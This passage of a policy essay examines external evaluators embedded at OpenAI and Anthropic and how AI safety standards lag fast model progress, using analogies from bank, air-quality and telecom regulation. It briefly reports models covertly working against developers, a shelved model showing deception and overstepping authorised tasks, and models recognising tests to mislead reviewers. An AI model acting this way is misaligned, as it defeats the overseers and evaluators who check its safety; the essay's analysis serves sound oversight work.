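- Apollo Research is investigating whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
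- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its pilot lasts six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that all four are good choices but that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

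The terms limit what the public will learn. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each participating staff member and decides whether to grant access beyond the initial agreement. Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the standing example, if a developer uses each model internally for three months before release, such a rule would always keep its most capable model out of public reports. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

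Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, allows OpenAI to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

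OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx says conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

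Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is standard practice for software flaws, since publishing one immediately would help attackers. But if a fix takes three months, readers in the standing example will hear about each flaw only after the next model is out.

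### METR at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest test so far of what outsiders can learn inside a company. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews. The staff saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, but they did not ask to try the models and were not given the chance.

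The access revealed information that no outsider could have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in its research as significant but not yet twofold. A private version of the same report was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and noting that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

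The reviewers also disagreed with the company about its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold is much weaker when only the company interprets it than when outsiders can dispute that interpretation in public.

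However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

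That judgement mattered a lot. According to Brinsa, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's staff weren't unanimous about the overall conclusion. They presumably used the redacted evidence to help choose between interpretations of the public data, and outsiders can't repeat that step.

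An earlier METR review had weaker legal protection but was published without redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. One likely reason Anthropic redacted nothing is that the reviewers had seen fewer trade secrets. If so, evaluators who gain deeper access will often be able to publish a smaller share of what they know, even under better terms.

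Redaction does less damage if somebody with authority can read the full version. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the whole METR report. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's interpretation without making secrets public.

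### Who can stop a release

A company's own release review can work. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Internal reviewers had full access and could act at once, before any of the embedded assessors had started work. But OpenAI set the standard and could relax it, and we can't tell from one refusal how many other models the company should have stopped.

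Embedded evaluators can warn the public, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its examiners, because the law put them there. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

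The objection about authority is stronger. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic several times, which is evidence against complete capture, but friendly relations could still affect which questions it asks. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they supervised. An AI law could copy this rule and also require regular rotation of examiners. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

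A law could also separate the job of checking the data from the job of deciding whether to stop. Resident examiners would confirm that the data were complete, and a board with no office in the company would apply stopping rules agreed before training ended. An examiner who had grown friendly with the staff could still misreport the evidence but could no longer soften the decision.

### Missed flaws and shared blind spots

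Even good reviewers miss things, and frequent releases give them more opportunities. Suppose every release in the standing example had a dangerous flaw, and each review independently missed it 5% of the time. Then for n releases

chance of at least one miss = 1 − 0.95^n

The chance of missing at least one flaw is about 19% after four releases, or one year of one developer's models, and 46% after twelve. With eight developers, reviewers would face 32 releases a year, and the chance would be 81%. These figures are based on a deliberately harsh assumption that every release has a flaw. If only one release in ten had a flaw, the chance over twelve releases would be about 6%.

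Reviews are rarely independent, though. The same people may reuse the same tests, or several groups may rely on the same data from the developer. A model that recognises a test can mislead every reviewer who uses that test. Reviewers may also analyse their evidence with the developer's own AI. METR used free Claude tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, so any weakness in Claude's analysis could have affected METR's results.

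Suppose there is a 4% chance that the flaw is of a kind that none of the tests can detect, and that otherwise each review misses it about 1% of the time. Each review still misses 5% overall, but the pattern changes:

| | Independent reviews | Reviews with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss in four releases | 19% | 8% |
| At least one miss in twelve releases | 46% | 15% |
| Flaw missed in all four releases | about 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 25 |
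| Two reviewers both miss the flaw in one release | 0.25% | 4% |

With a shared blind spot, a miss is less likely in any given year but can persist for years, while every clean review makes people more confident. A second reviewer also helps much less, reducing the chance of missing a flaw in one release from 5% to 4%, whereas a second independent reviewer would reduce it to 0.25%. A regulator therefore gains more from a reviewer with different methods than from another who repeats the same tests. OpenAI's group of assessors has some of this variety, since Goodfire examines the insides of models while others study their behaviour or the company's tests. When anyone finds a blind spot, reviewers should run the new test for it on every older model still in use.

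### How many reviewers

Staff numbers have to grow with the number of releases. METR's assessment took about 2.5 people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to answer one broad question about one company. If reviewing each release took the same effort, 32 releases a year would need

32 × 27.5 / 46 working weeks ≈ 19 full-time people

If each developer released a model every month, the same work would take 57 people. A law that covered four separate dangers might require four times as many, about 230. Each monthly release would change less, so reviewers could save some effort by concentrating on the changes.

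Residents make that saving easier because they already know the company. Suppose each developer needs two permanent residents, plus a quarter of a person for each release it makes in a year. Eight developers would then need 24 residents with quarterly releases and 40 with monthly ones. Auditors who start afresh each time would need 19 people and 57 people respectively. On these invented figures, residents need fewer people than auditors once each developer makes about six releases a year.

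Even if review staff grew in proportion to releases, the total risk would grow, because each review is another chance to miss a flaw. To keep the chance of any miss in a year at 5%, reviewers could miss no more than 1.3% of flaws with four releases a year and 0.16% with 32. Two independent reviews of every release would bring the miss rate close to 0.16%, but would double the work.

Time is also a constraint. An eleven-week assessment nearly fills a three-month release cycle, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI would exceed it. Evaluators also compete with AI companies for the same researchers, and the move from Little Rock to Dallas shows how much supervision can suffer when experienced staff leave at the same time.

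## Keeping standards current

To judge a model, reviewers need a standard that specifies which dangers to test for, which tasks to use and what results are acceptable. Developers keep releasing models while regulators write it, so the standard starts to become outdated before it takes effect.

### Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is how far capability has moved since regulators collected the evidence behind a rule. When growth is steady,

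regulatory lag = growth rate × age of the evidence

In the standing example, the frontier gains 12 points a year, or one a month, so a standard's lag in points equals the age of its evidence in months. If a regulator studies today's models, takes a year to write a standard and keeps it in force for two years, the standard is 12 points behind when it takes effect and 36 points behind when the regulator replaces it. A standard that takes seven years to write is 84 points behind when it takes effect.

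| Years to write | Years in force | Lag at the start | Lag when replaced | Average lag while in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 7 | 1 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| 7 | 2 | 84 | 108 | 96 |

Replacing a standard every year instead of every two years cuts the average lag by 6 points, however long the standard takes to write. That is a quarter of the lag for an agency that takes one year to write a standard, but hardly any of it for one that takes seven. A slow agency should therefore shorten its drafting before it schedules more frequent reviews. Frequent reviews would also overload it, because an agency that takes seven years to write a standard and replaces it every two would always have three or four drafts under way.

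A regulator can also aim ahead. If it expects the frontier to reach 124 halfway through the standard's life, it can write tests for models at that level. The remaining error then depends on the forecast:

forecast error = (actual growth rate − expected growth rate) × age of the evidence

If growth turns out to be 15 points a year instead of 12, the forecast will be 9 points too low after three years, which is much better than a lag of 36 points or more. But the regulator can't learn from a forecast of the index which new dangers will appear or how safeguards will fail, so its knowledge will still lag somewhat.

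Some parts of a standard barely go out of date. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, suits a model at 136 points about as well as one at 100. Test tasks, lists of known attacks and assumptions about what a model can't do become outdated much faster.

### How long rules take

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that significant American workplace safety standards took an average of seven years and nine months to issue. It examined 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that a quarter took ten years or more.

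At that average pace, an AI standard in the running example would arrive 93 points out of date. This probably overstates the lag, since an agency can keep collecting evidence while it drafts. But OSHA needed an average of 39 months to get from a published proposal to a final rule, so an agency that stopped updating its evidence at the proposal would still issue a standard 39 points out of date.

Experts and officials told GAO that OSHA's standards are slow to produce mainly because of extra procedures, shifting priorities and demanding courts. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. To do this, its staff must visit workplaces, usually with the employer's permission, and getting a survey approved takes at least a year. An AI regulator would find this easier because it would have perhaps eight developers to study instead of eight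 million worksites.

Deadlines seem to help. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of 55 months. The timetables may not be the only reason these were faster, because Congress also excused OSHA from certain procedures for at least three of the nine. OSHA's power to issue temporary standards for urgent hazards has helped much less. As of 2012, the agency had not used it since 1983, because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble.

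The law also doesn't require OSHA to review its old standards. In its first two years, OSHA adopted many industry standards wholesale, and the vast majority had not changed by 2012 despite decades of new machinery. An AI law that copies a particular version of a technical standard could easily freeze it in the same way.

### Planned adaptation

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton each told agencies to review their existing rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found little evidence that these reviews achieved much. Only the Bush initiative left a public account of what agencies had done, and even one of its senior advisers found it hard to identify specific changes it had produced.

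McCray and his colleagues reviewed 32 American review programmes, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found only five that met their definition of planned adaptation. Under that definition, the government commits in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

More than half failed a basic check, because the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had carried out the programme or that it dealt with the substance of rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Most of the others failed in one of two ways:

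- **Changing without learning:** an agency altered or scrapped rules without trying to find out what effects they had had.
- **Learning without changing:** an agency studied the effects of its rules but didn't use the results. The highway safety agency published a lively series of such studies, and its staff knew of no case in which one had led to an adjusted rule.

AI policy could easily fail in the second way, since evaluators publish many findings that no regulator has to act on. California's yearly review of its AI definitions carries this risk too, because the department in charge can only recommend changes.

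The five programmes that qualified cover air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. In aviation, accidents rather than a fixed schedule trigger the learning. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics charged that officials had resisted the board's recommendations. Authorities have since adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

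In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. Outsiders such as Congress imposed the main programmes on the agencies, and McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted the idea for itself.

Reviews also need secure funding. The National Academies used to revise nutrition standards about every five years, but after core funding ended they could do so only when they found sponsors for a particular review. The Dutch flood protection programme avoids this problem. Judge and Petersen's *Planned Adaptive Regulation* describes its dedicated fund, which averages €1.25 billion a year until 2032 and pays for research as well as construction. The programme reviews its main decisions every six years. An independent commissioner reports directly to parliament but has no formal power to decide, which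 again separates advice from decision-making.

### The air quality cycle

The best-developed American example is the review of air quality limits by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Clean Air Act requires the agency to complete a thorough review of its limits for six common pollutants every five years. EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency’s Process* (2024) sets out the steps:

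1. The agency asks the public for new information and publishes a plan with a timetable and the main scientific questions.
2. Its research office assesses the scientific literature, concentrating on studies published since the last review.
3. Its air office estimates people's exposure and risk under the current limit and possible alternatives, if there is enough new evidence to justify new estimates.
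4. The air office sets out the policy options.
5. The head of the agency proposes to keep or change the limit, and the public comments.
6. The agency answers the significant comments and publishes a final decision.

A committee of seven outside experts reviews the drafts in steps 2 to 4 and advises on the limit. It must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

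The reviews have changed what the agency measures as well as the limits it sets. Early limits on particle pollution covered all suspended particles. Studies then showed that smaller particles were more strongly linked to harm, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress helped by funding a ten-year research programme to inform upcoming reviews. An AI regulator may also find that it has been measuring the wrong thing, which it couldn't fix if its reviews could only raise or lower a limit.

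The agency has often missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015) reports that the agency finished a 2013 revision of the particle limits partly in response to a court order and consent agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Issues in the 114th Congress* (2015) describes another court order, which required a decision on ozone by October 2015. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, by CEI, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, examined more than 1,000 clean air deadlines of all kinds and found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

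Court deadlines can slip too. Environmental groups sued over a late review of nitrogen oxides, and in 2024 the EPA agreed to finish it by the end of 2028. Guillén (2026), in *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump’s successor*, reports that both sides have now agreed to wait until 2029. A lawyer for one of the groups said they did not expect the current administration to act responsibly and hoped for a better one. A right to sue therefore enforces a deadline only while someone with that right wants the decision.

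Changes between scheduled reviews have caused a different dispute. In 2020, the agency kept the yearly limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre after completing a review. In 2024, under a new president, it lowered the limit to 9. After another change of president, it asked a federal appeals court to throw out its own rule. The court refused in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). According to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the court held that the agency must complete a thorough review every five years but may revise a limit sooner without one.

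Harvard EELP's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) points out that this freedom lets the agency respond faster to new science. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026) observes that it also makes the 2024 limit easier for the current administration to reopen. An AI law could allow early revision only after a specified trigger, such as a serious incident or a score well above trend, and require a short independent assessment of the evidence each time.

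AI regulators should copy the sequence of steps but not the five-year interval, which in the standing example would allow 60 points of growth even if every review finished on time. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing AI governance every three or six months, with stricter controls that take effect automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear. Nobody has tested this proposal. It would probably work best if the frequent reviews only checked whether the evidence had changed, with a full revision once a year or after a trigger. Embedded evaluators could supply evidence continuously, so each revision wouldn't have to start with a new study.

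### Rules that update by formula

A regulator can avoid reopening a rule every year by writing a formula into it. Telephone regulators did this with price caps, which Britain introduced for British Telecom in 1984 and the FCC later adopted in the United States. Each year,

new cap = old cap × (1 + inflation − X)

Here X is the productivity gain the regulator expects from the company, beyond the gains already reflected in general inflation. Suppose a company may charge $100 for a set of services, inflation is 2% and X is 6.5%. The new cap is $100 × (1 + 0.02 − 0.065) = $95.50. If the company cuts its costs from $100 to $94, it keeps the extra $1.50, so it has a reason to become more efficient.

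Regulators can look up inflation, but they have to forecast X, and the FCC had trouble getting it right. For the large local telephone companies, it set X at 3.3% starting in 1991, with an option of 4.3% for companies that wanted to keep more of their profits. In 1995 it offered interim choices from 4.0% to 5.3%. In 1997 it settled on 6.5%, made up of 6.0% for expected productivity and 0.5% to give customers a share of the gains.

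In 1999, in *United States Telephone Association v. FCC*, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the 6.5% figure back to the FCC because the agency had not adequately explained why it chose 6.0% from a range of estimates, or why it kept the extra 0.5%. The next year, the FCC adopted a plan negotiated by part of the industry. The plan kept 6.5% temporarily to bring charges down to agreed targets, and then set X equal to inflation, which froze the cap.

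A wrong X does more damage every year it stays in place. Suppose inflation is 2% and the true productivity gain is 6.5% a year, but X stays at 3.3%. If costs and the cap both start at $100, after four years costs will have fallen to about $83 and the cap to about $95, so customers could be paying 14% more than the service costs to provide. If X were 6.5% and the true gain 3.3%, the company would have costs of about $95 under a cap of about $83, and would probably cut maintenance or investment.

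An AI standard could use a formula to keep its test tasks long enough. In the running example, a formula that assumes the index grows by 12 points a year would require 16-hour test tasks after two years, because that is the length models should be able to handle by then. If the index instead grew by 18 points a year, the frontier would reach 136 and models could handle 64-hour tasks, so the tests would be four times too short. If it grew by only 6 points a year, models could handle four-hour tasks, and evaluators would waste money building tests that were four times too long.

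Linking the formula to the latest measured index would be safer than linking it to a forecast, much as price caps use measured inflation. The regulator would then need a rule for changes in the index's scoring method, and somebody other than the developers would have to run the tests. Even a good formula only adjusts a number. Applying one could not have revealed that small particles matter more than large ones, so a formula has to supplement full reviews, not replace them.

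### Frozen tests and predictable tests

Financial regulators have shown what can happen when a test stays the same while the risks change. In 1992 Congress ordered a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of American mortgage lending. Their regulator finished the rule in 2001 and began enforcing it in 2002. Federal Reserve economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015).

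They found two main faults. The regulator never re-estimated the model while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending changed greatly in those years, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both faults led the regulator to underestimate the companies' future losses and capital needs. The government took control of the companies in September 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion.

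The Federal Reserve has written new scenarios each year for its stress tests of large banks, but this didn't make the results much less predictable. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that, for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. This may partly be because the banks' loans hadn't changed much. But a test with predictable results provides little new information, and banks can adjust their business to whatever it penalises.

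The same could happen with tests of AI safeguards. Suppose a standard lists 100 known attacks, and attackers replace half of their methods each year. After two years, only a quarter of the attacks in use are on the list. A model that blocks every listed attack and a third of the others would score 100% on the test but stop only half of real attacks.

Replacing the whole test each time would make models hard to compare. As a compromise, the regulator could replace the oldest quarter of the tasks every three months. Consecutive versions would then share three quarters of their tasks, which is enough for comparison, and no task would stay in use for more than a year. The regulator should also reconsider the kinds of task it includes, since new questions of the same kind can be as predictable as new stress scenarios were.

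### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards with experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act.

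In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's final text, the European Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month.

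Lawmakers moved the dates because the standards were late, not because they had new evidence about the risks. If the final standards reflected only what experts knew in May 2023, they would be 55 months old in December 2027, or 55 points behind in the running example. The true lag is probably much smaller, because the drafters can use newer evidence and many requirements, such as keeping records, go out of date slowly. But a duty that depends on a technical standard may protect nobody until the standard is ready. A law can reduce this risk by naming an interim standard that applies if the permanent one is late.

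General-purpose models come under a separate code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they meet the Act's requirements. A review of the code is expected at least every two years. Drafting began in autumn 2024, so by a first review in July 2027 the oldest evidence behind the code would be nearly three years old, a lag of about 33 points. The code reduces this problem by leaving much of the detail to the companies' own safety frameworks, which they must reassess every year. This keeps the detail more current but gives companies more control over the standard they have to meet.

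### Statute, delegated rule or technical standard

Technical standards can take as long to produce as legislation, contrary to a common assumption. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the standards bodies had already been working for about three years when lawmakers postponed the duties. The postponement took only about eight months from proposal to law. A legislature can evidently act fast when a deadline is close and the change is a relief to industry, but it may not tighten a rule as quickly.

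Delegated rules, which the Commission can use to change the AI Act's compute threshold, fall in between. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend this to six. In the standing example, this adds 3 to 6 points to the lag from the Commission's own drafting.

It makes sense to assign each part of a standard according to how fast it ages and how political it is:

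| Where to put it | What belongs there | How often to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | How much risk is acceptable, who decides, the duty to review, and funding | Rarely |
| Delegated rule | Which developers and dangers the rules cover, and what triggers an early review | Every year |
| Technical standard | Test methods, task lengths and known attacks | Every three to six months |

The statute should set the acceptable level of risk because that is a political choice, and because if experts revised it every few months, they could gradually loosen it without anyone noticing. Updating technical standards on the schedule in the table would require a small permanent staff, because committees of part-time volunteers are unlikely to keep up.

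### The cost of frequent change

Companies have good reasons to dislike rules that keep changing. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, says that existing firms have adapted to the current rules, value predictability, and fear that revisions will only make rules stricter. Regulators worry about looking arbitrary. McCray and colleagues also ask whether it is fair for an agency to punish a company for breaking a rule that it may soon relax.

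The dispute over fine particles shows that this worry is realistic. Factories take years to plan, and the limit has been in doubt since 2024. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026) announced that business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Chamber argues that the ruling lets administrations of either party upend the rules without fully understanding the science or considering costs. It represents companies that would pay for the stricter limit, but its point about instability applies equally to a government that wants to loosen a limit.

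A simple model shows how to balance the costs of change against the costs of lag. Let K be the total cost of one revision to regulators and companies, f the number of years between revisions, c the yearly cost of each point of lag, g the growth rate and w the years it takes to write a standard. Then

yearly cost = K / f + c × g × (w + f / 2)

and the cheapest interval is

f = √(2K / (c × g))

Suppose a revision costs as much as leaving the standard 6 points out of date for a year, so K = 6c. With growth of 12 points a year, the best interval between revisions is one year. If growth doubles, the best interval falls to about eight and a half months, and if growth quadruples, to six months. The best frequency of revision therefore rises with growth, but less than proportionally. In this model each extra point of lag costs the same, so the calculated interval is too long when a dangerous ability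 is about to become reliable.

Developers can also plan for change if they know when it will come and which parts of the standard it can affect. A regulator could publish review dates years ahead, confine each technical revision to tests and methods, and give developers a fixed period to adapt. However, the adaptation period increases lag, and in the standing example three months' notice adds 3 points.

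Lobbying is harder to deal with, because each review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can usually afford to send experts to every review. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid reopening rules partly because they expect to be outspent. Separating the review of evidence from the decision helps, because a company that wants a weaker test would first have to persuade independent scientists in public. The regulator could also use a levy on developers to pay for outside experts who don't work for the industry.

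### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature or agency renews it. This forces a review even when everyone would rather leave the rule alone, and it is a good way to remove precautions that are no longer needed. IRGC gives the example of cast metal parts. Regulators once required extra metal in them because nobody fully understood the casting process. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. Early AI rules will probably include similar safety margins, some of which should expire.

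A sunset clause is much riskier for a core protection, because opponents can end the protection just by blocking its renewal. Suppose a rule needs renewal every two years and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing through deadlock. Over ten years and five renewals, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. In the running example, a six-month lapse would let each developer release two models with no rule in place.

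Under an ordinary sunset clause, a standard expires if regulators don't renew it in time, so those who dislike the rule gain from delay. The law could instead keep the old standard in force, with a stricter limit, until regulators finish the review. Developers would then have a reason to want the review done on time.

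## Preparing for growth to speed up

In the standing example, every review deadline, change plan and set of test tasks assumes that the frontier gains 12 points a year. If growth doubles, an overseer with a 6-point alarm needs six months to notice. Suppose officials then spend another six months agreeing on what to do. By that time the frontier is at 124 points instead of 112, and models succeed at the dangerous task 98% of the time, when the plan expected 50%. In general,

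points ahead of plan = (actual growth − planned growth) × (time to notice + time to act)

Noisy scores make it hard to notice a speed-up much sooner, but officials can act sooner if they decide in advance what to do. They could tighten safeguards whenever growth runs above trend, as bank regulators do with capital requirements. Or they could limit growth itself, as people at the leading AI companies began to propose in 2026.

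### How bank regulators prepare for a boom

Banks lend freely in booms, and many of those loans go bad in the bust that follows. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. When lending grows unusually fast, national regulators can make banks hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. When the boom ends, regulators release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

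The committee's guide to setting the buffer uses total lending to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP. The gap is the difference between this percentage and its long-run trend. The guide suggests no buffer if the gap is below 2 percentage points and the full 2.5% if it is above 10. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If lending is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra $2.5 billion of capital. Banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

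Regulators can measure lending fairly well, but they can't be sure of the current trend until years later. In 2011 the Federal Reserve economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl studied estimates of the gap between lending and its trend in the United States. They compared the gaps officials would have calculated at the time with those calculated later from fuller data, and found that the revisions were as large as the gaps. Corrections to the lending figures explained little of this. Most of the revisions came from changes in the estimated trend, because a trend line is least certain at its latest end, which is the part a regulator needs. They estimated that false signals could lead banks to cut a large volume of lending, though interest rates on loans would rise only modestly.

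British officials worked around a misleading trend. Britain's gap was far below zero in the late 2010s, so the buffer would have been zero under the guide. The Bank of England thought the lending boom before 2008 had pulled the trend too high, and by late 2018 it required a 1% buffer anyway. In March 2020 it cut the buffer to zero to help banks lend through the pandemic.

An AI regulator would have the same problem with its trend line. Suppose a rule adds review time before each release, rising from zero when the frontier is 3 points above trend to eight weeks when it is 12 points above. A year after growth doubles, the frontier is 12 points above the old trend, so the rule requires eight weeks. But if the regulator keeps refitting a straight line to the last two years of scores, the line gets steeper, and the gap at that point is less than 3 points, so the rule requires no extra review.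 After another year the gap disappears, although growth is still twice as fast as planned. The regulator should therefore publish a fixed trend line and move it only by an explicit decision.

### A buffer for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes carrying the bank buffer over to AI models that companies use internally. The July proposal is "macro-prudential" because it looks for risk building up across the whole industry, whereas most AI safety rules deal with one model or company at a time. Its main measure is

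compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Effective compute usually means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

Two other measures adjust the safeguards. One counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of independent testing through the public interface count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 300. The other scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with high compute-at-risk, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would face tighter controls, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits.

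A Capability Surge Index replaces the credit gap. It tracks how fast compute-at-risk is rising across the most important companies, and adds two quicker inputs: how fast scores are rising on tests of autonomous work, and whether any model has crossed a danger level declared in advance. When the index rises, a government coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening controls, but it could choose not to tighten them. Mehta calls this "guided discretion". A model that crossed a danger level could trigger tighter controls at once.

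Mehta argues for this design but hasn't tested it. The American agencies the paper suggests as hosts have no authority to demand the reports the design relies on. The paper proposes exercises that time one team's response to an incident simulated by another, such as a theft by an insider. An easier first test would be to run the surge index on past data and see whether it would have flagged the faster growth of 2024.

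The index may fail that test. Autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leader, so compute-at-risk stays the same if every company's models become twice as autonomous at once. The index would then have to rely on its quicker inputs to detect an industry-wide build-up, which is its purpose. Mehta also wants to measure growth over windows of a few weeks to a few quarters. With scores as noisy as those in the standing example, a window that short could easily miss growth doubling from 12 to 24 points a year.

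Controls would also relax when growth slowed. Mehta thinks this would help the scheme survive changes of government. But while some of the danger of a bank boom passes when the boom ends, a model that can break into computer systems can still do so if progress stops. A slowdown is a good reason to review models less often, but not to remove safeguards against abilities they already have.

The paper itself identifies several weaknesses in the analogy. Accountants can audit a bank's capital but not a model's capability. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for an AI model. A central bank can rescue the financial system after a buffer fails, but nobody could do the same if a misaligned AI system spread. Mehta concedes that borrowed ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and says pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them.

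### The pacing proposals

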